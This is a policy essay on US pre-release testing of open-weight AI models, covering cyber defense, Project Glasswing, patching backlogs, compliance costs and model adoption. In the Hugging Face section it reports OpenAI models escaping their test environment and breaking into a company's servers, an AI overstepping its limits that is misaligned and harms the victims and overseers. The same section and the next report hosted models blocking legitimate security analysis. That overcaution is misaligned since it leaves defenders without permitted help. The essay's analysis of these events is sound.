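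A voluntary test of a model's hacking ability could be worth running even if it never stopped a release, because it can give defenders time to prepare. If testers discover in the first week that a model can break into a common hospital system and tell the manufacturer that day, the manufacturer has about three weeks to prepare a fix before the model is published. Trusted partners with early access could look for similar problems in their own networks. A few weeks' notice helps much less in biology, where defenses take far longer to prepare, so the value of a biology test depends almost entirely on whether the developer acts on the result.

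## Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

A warning from government testers can help defenders prepare for a release, but many supporters of open models think the release itself also helps defenders. The July industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that many outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

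Dario Amodei published a reply for Anthropic three days later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). He agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But he thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, and wanted testing before release to answer the question. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported that critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. They may be right about the motive, but Nvidia, which signed the letter, has an equally obvious one, and neither motive helps determine whether open weights favor attackers or defenders.

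The signatories wrote that open models "broaden defensive capability", which is almost certainly true, since anyone can use them for defense. Amodei disputed a stronger claim, that defenders would gain more than attackers. The signatories didn't make that claim, but they would need it to show that a release makes people safer overall.

Their point about inspection relies on an only partly valid comparison with open-source software. A programmer can read source code, spot a flaw and submit a fix that users receive in the next update. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and the developer can't update copies that other people have downloaded. Outside researchers do learn useful things from open models, including how to build better safeguards, but they could learn the same things from a model that the government had tested first.

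### When both sides have the same model

Suppose a program has N flaws that somebody could find. Attackers find a share a of them and defenders find a share d. Defenders manage to fix a share f of what they find before anyone exploits it. If the two sides search independently, then

flaws left for attackers = N·a·(1 − d·f)

Here is an invented example with 100 flaws.

| Situation | a | d | f | Flaws left |
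|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a strong model | 10% | 10% | 100% | 9 |
| Only defenders have one | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| Both sides have one | 50% | 50% | 100% | 25 |
| Both sides have a much better one | 90% | 90% | 100% | 9 |
| Both have the better one, but fixing is slow | 90% | 90% | 20% | 74 |

Giving attackers and defenders the same tool helps attackers at first, because they find many flaws that defenders miss. As the tool improves, defenders find nearly all the flaws and the danger falls, but only if they can fix what they find.

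It is probably too pessimistic to assume that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. Two people who run the same model on the same code will often find the same flaws, so a defender who fixes them quickly leaves the attacker few to exploit.

Who benefits therefore depends on who gets the model first, whether defenders can fix a flaw faster than attackers can exploit it, and who has the skill and computing power to run the model. If no defense exists, f is zero and it doesn't matter how much defenders know.

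### Giving chosen defenders a head start

Anthropic tried the arrangement in the second row with Project Glasswing, launched on April 7, 2026. It gave a group of large companies access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work while withholding the model from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

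The model soon found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

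In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details. Independent tests do show that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting vulnerabilities. On one CAISI test, it achieved 57 percent of the attack goals, compared with 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. But exploiting vulnerabilities is a different skill from finding them, so Schneier could still be right.

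*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the head start worked. Mosk used public records of software vulnerabilities to compare 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese companies. The increase was even larger for the most damaging flaws, and it included flaws that no automatic test can confirm. The average company went from recording about 4 flaws a month as its own discoveries to 32. Companies took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

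Mosk also found that, before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing companies' published flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese companies.

The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell from 1.4 to 0.5 percent mostly because the companies disclosed more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 companies together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and 1.4 percent of that is about 5. Disclosures then rose by roughly 470 a month to about 850, and 0.5 percent of that is about 4. Mosk also found no change in the number of exploited flaws when he compared the companies with large non-Chinese ones. The extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, which was a risk because publishing a flaw also tells criminals about it. But there is little sign that attackers had fewer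 flaws to use.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese companies, the increase in disclosures was only about 40 percent, and that comparison covers just the first two months. A bigger limitation for the open-weights debate is that Mosk measured what happens when defenders go first, because attackers didn't have a model as good as Mythos for most of the study. Nobody has yet measured what happens when both sides get such a model on the same day, as they would if a developer published the weights without giving defenders early access.

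### Who is left out

AISI describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems" to prepare. Most defenders don't have that access. In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Glasswing then had about 200 members, but Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools.

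The signatories have a good point here. A closed developer has to decide whom to trust, which takes time and inevitably excludes many honest people. Publication gives the model to every defender who can run it, including independent security researchers, whom Glasswing left out. These researchers earn money by reporting flaws to software companies. Mosk found that after the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there, but about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. The researchers went looking where they had less competition, so some of the benefit reached companies without access.

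Publishing a model's weights gives defenders no head start. Criminals can use the weights on the first day, while a hospital may need weeks to get approval to install a new program.

### Fixing is slower than finding

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Many of the fixes weren't yet overdue, because the usual deadline is 90 days.

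The figures looked worse in November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of its open-source work, with only 217 marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the record.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public. Even so, only about 3 percent of those had been fixed. The record may also be missing fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings when its detailed record listed 202. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

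Some of the findings were never worth fixing. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and judged six others to be minor. Claude rated 91.5 percent of one set of findings as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent of them as serious. Checking such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on real flaws, so a model that finds more flaws can lower f.

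The contrast with Mosk's results is mostly due to who fixes the flaws. Large companies employ people to repair their own code, while much open-source software depends on volunteers, who also have to deal with reports from strangers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Much of the partners' work was on their own products, so the figure is less alarming than it would be if volunteers had to fix every flaw.

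A patch also protects only those who install it. Mosk could observe when companies released fixes, but not when their customers installed them. A hospital scanner running last year's software stays vulnerable even if its manufacturer releases a fix quickly. Attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

Publishing a strong model can help with the earlier steps, though it doesn't by itself speed up this last one. A maintainer can use an open model to check reports, write fixes and test them without paying for each request. If the number of finders grew but the number of fixers didn't, we would end up close to the last row of the table. The number of finders will grow anyway as open models improve, so more help for maintainers is worthwhile whatever the government decides about testing.

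### The attack on Hugging Face

The letter's strongest supporting example is an AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on July 16, 2026, eight days before the letter. The attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the often-repeated account of how staff used AI to work out what an attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the analysis required sending in real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what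 would usually take days.

After Hugging Face published a longer account, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attackers were closed models too. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. In this case, an open model helped to investigate damage done by closed ones.

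By running GLM-5.2, Hugging Face got a model that would do the analysis, and it kept the stolen passwords in the log on its own computers. A closed developer can offer the first advantage by checking who its customers are. Anthropic already had a program for approved security workers in May, and in October it added a tier that covers incident response and malware analysis. On a set of 50 cyber tasks, the safeguards still blocked 46 for users in the defensive tier, compared with all 50 for ordinary users and none for approved attack testers. It is unclear whether the defensive tier would have allowed Hugging Face's analysis. Using that tier would not have kept the data on Hugging Face's own machines, and a company that applies after a break-in may have to wait.

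The problem isn't unique to Hugging Face. Krell, a security worker at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used an older Claude model because the newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. SC Media also noted that the US government had temporarily restricted access to Mythos and Fable. Each model was a single point of failure for defenders who depended on it, since they could have lost access overnight through no fault of their own. Nobody can take away a defender's copy of GLM-5.2 in the same way. But attackers can study their own copy of an open model until they find a way to fool it, then use the same trick against everyone who relies on that model for defense.

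Hugging Face advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The episode also doesn't show that defenders need the best model to have open weights, since GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs despite being several months behind the leading closed models.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

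When Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, it presented the break-in as proof that defenders need "open, frontier agentic systems". It also wrote in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that GLM-5.2 helped "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face credited the model with the analysis. It also described closing the hole, rebuilding machines and replacing passwords, but did not attribute that work to GLM-5.2.

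The alliance had more than 120 members by August 4, and they build and share security tools. A working group had also drafted guidelines for sharing information about AI incidents, and the Linux Foundation published the draft for comment. Under the draft, companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and the organizers would warn those affected, look for repeated failures and publish advice.

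Most of what the members have contributed isn't a frontier model, so a testing scheme for frontier models wouldn't cover it. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists programs that restrict what an AI agent can access, check its identity, record its actions or scan code for flaws. Cisco released two small models that locate known vulnerabilities in code. CrowdStrike trained a small Nvidia model to turn ordinary questions into searches of security records, and reported 96 percent accuracy in its own tests.

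Small models and tools are also what many defenders can realistically use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed, so even a version compressed to four bits per weight takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A criminal group or a large bank can rent the chips to run that. A rural hospital with one computer technician probably won't run such a model, however generous its license, and depends mainly on its suppliers to find and fix flaws. Hugging Face had spare chips and staff who work with AI for a living, so it is a fairly unusual victim.

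Nvidia, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation belong to both the alliance and Glasswing, so they evidently see some use in each approach, even though the two look like rivals. Nvidia wrote that defenders need closed and open models together, and that openness should come with "rigorous evaluation", among other things. It opposes "blanket restrictions", but a voluntary test of the strongest models is not a blanket restriction.

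### When there is no patch

Amodei worries most about biology. A hypothetical model that helps somebody produce a dangerous pathogen can be compared with one that finds a serious flaw in a web browser.

The browser's developer can write a fix in days or weeks, test it on a computer and send it to hundreds of millions of people at almost no cost per copy. If the fix is faulty, the developer can send another. A vaccine has to go through laboratory work and human trials, and then factories have to make it and clinics have to give it to people one at a time. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of why this takes years. He slightly overstates the delay for the first doses, which arrived within a year of the virus's genome becoming public, but production and vaccination took much longer, and a disease can spread around the world in a few weeks.

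In the formula, f is close to zero for those months, so making d larger by giving more researchers a better model changes very little. The slow steps are trials, manufacturing and distribution, and publishing a model would do little to shorten them. The scientists who could benefit are also fewer and easier to identify than the people who maintain software, so a developer could give them access without publishing the weights.

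This argument also has limits. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and there is little public evidence about how much an open model helps with these. Some defenses, such as better ventilation and stocks of protective masks, work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance. An open model could also help a public health laboratory in a country that closed developers don't serve. But if tests showed that a model gave an attacker substantial help, it would be hard to find a defensive benefit of publication that outweighed this. The same finding for hacking wouldn't show that publication favored attackers, because the model might help defenders just as much.

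### Whether testing would hold defenders back

Testing can answer only part of the question Amodei hopes it will settle. Testers can measure how well a model finds flaws, exploits them and writes fixes. Reporting these scores separately would be useful, since a model that writes good patches but poor exploits is much better for defenders than one that does the reverse. But the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how quickly maintainers respond and hospitals install updates, which no test of a model can measure.

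If a test suggests that defenders would gain more than attackers from a model, that is a good reason to publish it, but not to have skipped the test, which supplied some of the evidence. Anyone who argues that skipping the test would help defenders has to show that testing would keep a useful model from them.

A test that runs while the developer is still preparing the release delays nobody. If the test does push the release back, attackers have to wait too, so the delay is harmful on balance only if defenders would have gained more from the model in that time than attackers. A 30-day wait does defenders little harm if an equally good open model is already available.

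The break-in at Hugging Face shows how delaying the release of open weights could hurt defenders. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, and Hugging Face was using it to analyze the attack in the week of July 13. If a review had delayed publication by 30 days, the weights would have come out on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in. Its staff would have needed another model, perhaps DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was already available but weaker. The US scheme wouldn't have applied to Z.ai, but an American developer's model could easily be in the same position.

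Officials could reduce this drawback by letting security teams run a model on their own machines once the government finished its first tests, while the rest of the review continued. Glasswing gave its members a similar head start, though Anthropic set the terms and members used the model through its service. An open-weight developer that lent out its weights would risk a leak, but if it planned to publish them a few weeks later, a leak would mostly cut the head start short.

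## What testing would cost open-model developers

Developers do much of the work in a government review. Opponents of including open-weight models in the scheme argue that reviews would most burden the developers with the least money, that those developers couldn't safely refuse, and that big closed-model companies helped write rules that hardly anyone else can read. Each objection has a decent answer on its own, but they are harder to answer together, because a small developer can tolerate a month's delay much more easily when the rules are clear than when they are secret.

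### Thirty days in secure storage

The review Axios described in August would involve a wait of up to 30 days, secure storage, access logs and limits on which employees could use the model. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) interprets those limits as covering the developer's own staff.

Waiting is probably a bigger burden for developers than storage. GLM-5.2 was the best downloadable model for roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026, until Moonshot published Kimi K3. A 30-day wait would have used up most of that lead. A developer can avoid some of the delay by finishing other work during the review, but officials want to review models that are as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves less to finish.

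The limits on access could also lengthen the delay. Hosting companies and the programmers who maintain the software that runs models often need the weights early so that their code works on launch day. If they couldn't get the weights during the review, they could start preparing only when it ended.

A large company with a security department can handle all this. But for a start-up that spends $5 million a month and has $60 million left, a month of waiting would use up a twelfth of its money. A university laboratory might struggle to find secure storage, and a volunteer project that posts its weights throughout training couldn't comply, because it never has a private model to hand over. A proper worst-case test would add the cost of imitating a well-funded attacker. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss imitated one with a seven-figure computing budget.

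A capability threshold would spare most open-model developers the cost of testing. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The American open-weight developers nearest the frontier include Amazon and Meta, which can afford a locked room for testing. Thinking Machines had the staff and money to run a fairly elaborate test, but it didn't consider Inkling a frontier model.

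Even with the threshold, some developers could have models dangerous enough to test but too little money to test them comfortably. A start-up such as Reflection might reach the frontier, and a small security firm could get a strong hacking model cheaply by fine-tuning someone else's. The government could help by storing these developers' models on its own computers and paying for the retraining. It could also relax the storage rules for weights that will be public in a month anyway.

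David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, worries more broadly about delay. He wrote that an agency for testing AI would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue Americans' driver's licenses, and would create long queues of models awaiting approval, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026).

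How long the queue gets depends on how many models qualify. On average,

models under review = models submitted per year × length of a review in years

If 24 models a year qualified and each review took a month, the government would be testing two models at a time. That seems manageable, since CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. If every fine-tuned copy counted and 1,200 models a year qualified, the government would be testing 100 at a time, and Sacks would be right.

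The June order caps the government's preview at 30 days. Companies had pushed for a shorter period than the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Times of Oman's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026), which cites CNN. But the order doesn't specify what happens if testers need longer, so a developer could, at least formally, publish after 30 days anyway.

### Whether a developer can say no

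Two episodes in June 2026 are the main reason to doubt that the scheme is voluntary.

The administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models and failed, according to an official quoted by Axios. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

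Amazon's report of a way around Fable's safeguards apparently triggered the controls, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Mythos 5 returned first, to a limited set of "trusted partners". The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again on July 1.

OpenAI appeared to act on the hint. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its CEO, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it didn't want the process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days after the limited launch, the administration approved a broad release.

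The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which Lawfare published in October, also calls them licensing, but Conner wrote the Center's analysis too, so the two count as one opinion.

Others on both the right and the left reached the same conclusion separately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, used similar words to Nolan.

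The administration's order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the White House maintains that the government shouldn't regulate AI, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. The article describes the resulting policy as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

"Licensing" seems a fair word for what happened to GPT-5.6. Its developer was ready to sell it, waited because the government asked, and went ahead when the government agreed. It's less clear that this has become a system. Both episodes came before officials had finished the framework, and Meta didn't mention any permission when it published Muse Spark Open in October.

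Anthropic had been working with CAISI since 2024. The ban came after it declined to delay a release, not because it had refused a test. An open-weight developer therefore has more reason to worry about whether it can refuse what officials ask for after a test than whether it can refuse the test itself.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that developers who ignore the government's concerns know they could face legal and financial retaliation. In February, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, and a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Anthropic could afford to fight the label, but a start-up with a year of cash might give in before a judge considered its case, even if the case was strong. It might well be strong, since *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation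 Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

But the exemption gives such a developer little protection. Export controls don't depend on the framework, so the Commerce Department could try to apply them to an exempt model. They would be of limited use once the weights were published, though Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work at the right chokepoints, and only there. A nervous official would therefore want to act before publication. Without a review, that official might have only a rumor or a competitor's complaint as evidence.

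Even so, inclusion would probably increase the pressure on open-weight developers, because officials would learn about a powerful model while they could still stop its release. Testing is meant to give them that chance if the model is dangerous, but it could seriously harm the developer if officials are mistaken or dislike the company. Under such pressure, the developer of a closed model can compromise by restricting customer access for two weeks, as OpenAI did, while an open-weight developer would have to withhold the weights altogether.

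### Who gains when open models wait

Regulatory capture means that companies turn a rule meant to protect the public into one that protects them from competitors. Sacks accuses Anthropic of attempting this by using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* argues more generally that licensing can become a "competitive moat" around established companies.

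Testing could burden small developers more than large ones even if everyone involved were sincere, because much of the cost of a review is the same whatever the developer's size. If a review cost $2 million, it would equal 10 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $20 million, but 0.01 percent for one earning $20 billion.

The big closed developers also helped shape the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites Politico. They asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

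But the framework these companies commented on covers closed models, mostly their own, and exempts those of their open rivals. The companies may still have tried to burden those rivals, since nobody has reported what they asked for on open weights. If they did try, commenting on the framework wasn't enough to get the rules they wanted.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's public policy requests only roughly match their commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies had warned policymakers about powerful open models, and noted that closed developers stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones. In Massachusetts, though, the two companies backed different versions of a safety bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't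 comply. OpenAI's version included none of these provisions.

| Company | How it gains | What it has asked for | Does this serve its interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Testing before release, and regular independent tests | Partly, since it would hinder open rivals at the frontier but also bind Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Mostly sells access to closed models | A national framework, and a state bill without the independent tests | Mostly, though it also signed the letter in favor of open weights |
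| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who runs models | No premature or blanket restrictions on open models | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Hosts open models | The same, as a signatory of the letter | Yes |

Other signatories have similar stakes. Reflection makes open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that can build on them. Microsoft is harder to classify because it also sells access to closed models.

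Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, Kahn reported. Amodei also wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models". Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or models below the frontier. Such exemptions would be unwise for a company that wanted to keep small competitors out, but they don't help a well-funded open-weight developer at the frontier, the kind of rival that most threatens Anthropic's prices.

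These motives don't make anyone's argument wrong. Motives matter when we have to take someone's word, such as a company's unpublished claim that its model is safe. They matter much less when outsiders can check the claim. Anyone can confirm that Meta has no way to delete other people's copies of Muse Spark Open, and the British government has measured how well open models hack.

Examining the rule itself is a better way to check for regulatory capture. If a test applied to every model above a published threshold, whoever made it, established companies would find it hard to use the test to keep out competitors. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, more than 3,000 of which compete in San Francisco while following many safety rules, though he concedes that big chains find compliance easier. But the comparison makes the current scheme look better than it is, because restaurant owners can read the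 health code, while AI developers have no published equivalent.

### Rules that most developers cannot read

Axios reported in September that the companies briefed in August couldn't scan or photograph the framework, so even they are working largely from memory. A source summarized the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

Developers who were not in the discussions know less than those who were. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left out smaller and open-source companies. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

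An open-model developer can't tell from public information whether its next model qualifies for testing. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the threshold is classified and that the NSA's director sets it and decides which models meet it. The developer can ask, but that means asking to enter a process whose terms it hasn't seen. It can't budget for the review or tell its investors when the model will launch.

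Officials have said little to defend the secrecy. One told reporters on August 3 that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but not for the deadlines, the storage rules or the definition of a covered model.

In a September 9 letter, twenty-eight organizations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages "smaller and open-source labs" and could enable regulatory capture. So people who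 want more oversight share part of Sacks's complaint.

Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request for the document on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government first handed over 132 pages, which disclosed very little (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). At the end of October, it withheld the framework itself and everything else on its list.

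Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government now argues that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. When asked for the scheme's legal basis, the government cited a draft executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed the final one, and withheld the draft too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed in early November.

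The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government says it drew the partners from the companies' confidential customer lists. That is sensible for companies that sell access, but an open-weight developer may have no customer list, because people download its models without telling it who they are. It would need another way to find the hospitals and utilities that should get early access, and nobody outside the process knows whether the framework provides one.

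The framework's secrecy is a strong argument for publishing it but a weaker one for exempting open models. An exempt developer also depends on a document it can't read, and officials could change the definition without telling it. But if officials included open models before publishing the framework, they would extend the scheme to many developers who weren't part of the discussions. Publishing it first would take the government little effort and remove most of this complaint.

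### What closed-model companies pay instead

Exempting open-weight models would shift the burden of testing onto companies with closed models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, as TechCentral.ie reported. If two companies built equally capable models, only the one that kept its weights private would face the wait, the storage rules and the unclear definition.

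Leaving open models out of testing might help their developers catch up. According to Nolan, some of those developers fear it would hurt them instead, because cautious customers may prefer a closed model that looks "government-approved". A bank that has to justify its software to regulators could find even an informal review reassuring. The framework has no pass mark, so tested models would mostly not have been approved in any real sense, but the appearance of approval could still affect sales.

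A developer could also avoid review by publishing its model's weights, but this would be a poor bargain for most companies. If a closed model would earn $100 million a month for ten months, until a successor replaced it, a one-month delay would cost $100 million, or 10 percent of the total. Publishing the weights would probably cost the developer much more, because anyone could then host the same model and charge less.

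The incentive matters more for a company that is undecided about releasing its weights. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it loses less by giving a model away, and it has already moved one Muse Spark model from closed to open. Meta might not have to publish the weights if stating a plan to do so were enough for the exemption.

The events of June give open-model developers who expect government restrictions one more reason to publish quickly. Anthropic lost access to its market for more than two weeks because the government could order it to switch off its models. No such order could withdraw weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. The developers most likely to expect restrictions are those whose models look most dangerous.

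## How exemption affects the spread of American open models abroad

The White House also has a foreign-policy reason to let developers publish quickly. It wants people in other countries to build on American open models rather than Chinese ones, and a review that delays American models could undermine that goal. The exemption probably helps a little, but American open models trail the best Chinese ones by much more than a month, and most open models that people download are far too small for the testing scheme to cover.

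### Why Washington promotes open models

The policy dates from July 2025, when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave several practical reasons to favor open models. Startups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, for example, and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to a vendor. The plan also said open models have "geostrategic value" because they "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research". Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as somewhat unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

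The same month, Trump ordered a program to sell American AI abroad in complete packages that include chips, data, models and applications. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025) calls for other countries to adopt American standards and ways of governing AI as well as the technology. The Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026 (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program*). Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by early July, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

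Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that an export package can't include an open-weight model from a Chinese company. A model's owner must normally be at least 51 percent American. But another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that an open-weight model could also qualify if an American company deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports it. An American company could presumably include a French open model in a package this way.

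The government's help with exports comes with conditions. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes the Action Plan as saying that export deals should meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". A developer exempt from testing before release could therefore still face security requirements when it asked for help selling its model abroad.

Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the 24-page national security technology strategy that the White House published in August 2026, though the strategy includes a warning that its lists aren't comprehensive.

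Officials care whose models people use because they expect adoption to bring influence. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data and writes software around it has a reason to stay with that model family. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps developers improve them, which leads to more adoption. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the country whose models the world builds on will collect the commercial returns and gain lasting influence over security and standards.

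The argument about standards is more convincing than the one about money. Alibaba earns nothing directly when a Brazilian company runs a free copy of the Qwen model on its own computers, though Alibaba might earn money if the company later rented its cloud computing services.

### What the adoption figures count

Chinese open models lead American ones on all the usual measures of adoption. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. The table gives the report's figures.

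| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, total to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Includes repeated automatic downloads, and misses private copies |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | Misses models that nobody published |
| Share of tokens through OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | At most 27.3% | Covers one service and its ten busiest open models |

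A download is any request for a model's files. A company whose software fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and runs it for years adds one. Derivatives are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one, so they are better evidence than downloads that someone is building on it. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models and counts the tokens. These counts measure actual use, but OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

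None of these figures shows how widely people abroad use American models. Lambert and Brand assign each download to the model developer's country, not the downloader's, so a download of Llama adds to the American total whether it comes from Texas or Indonesia.

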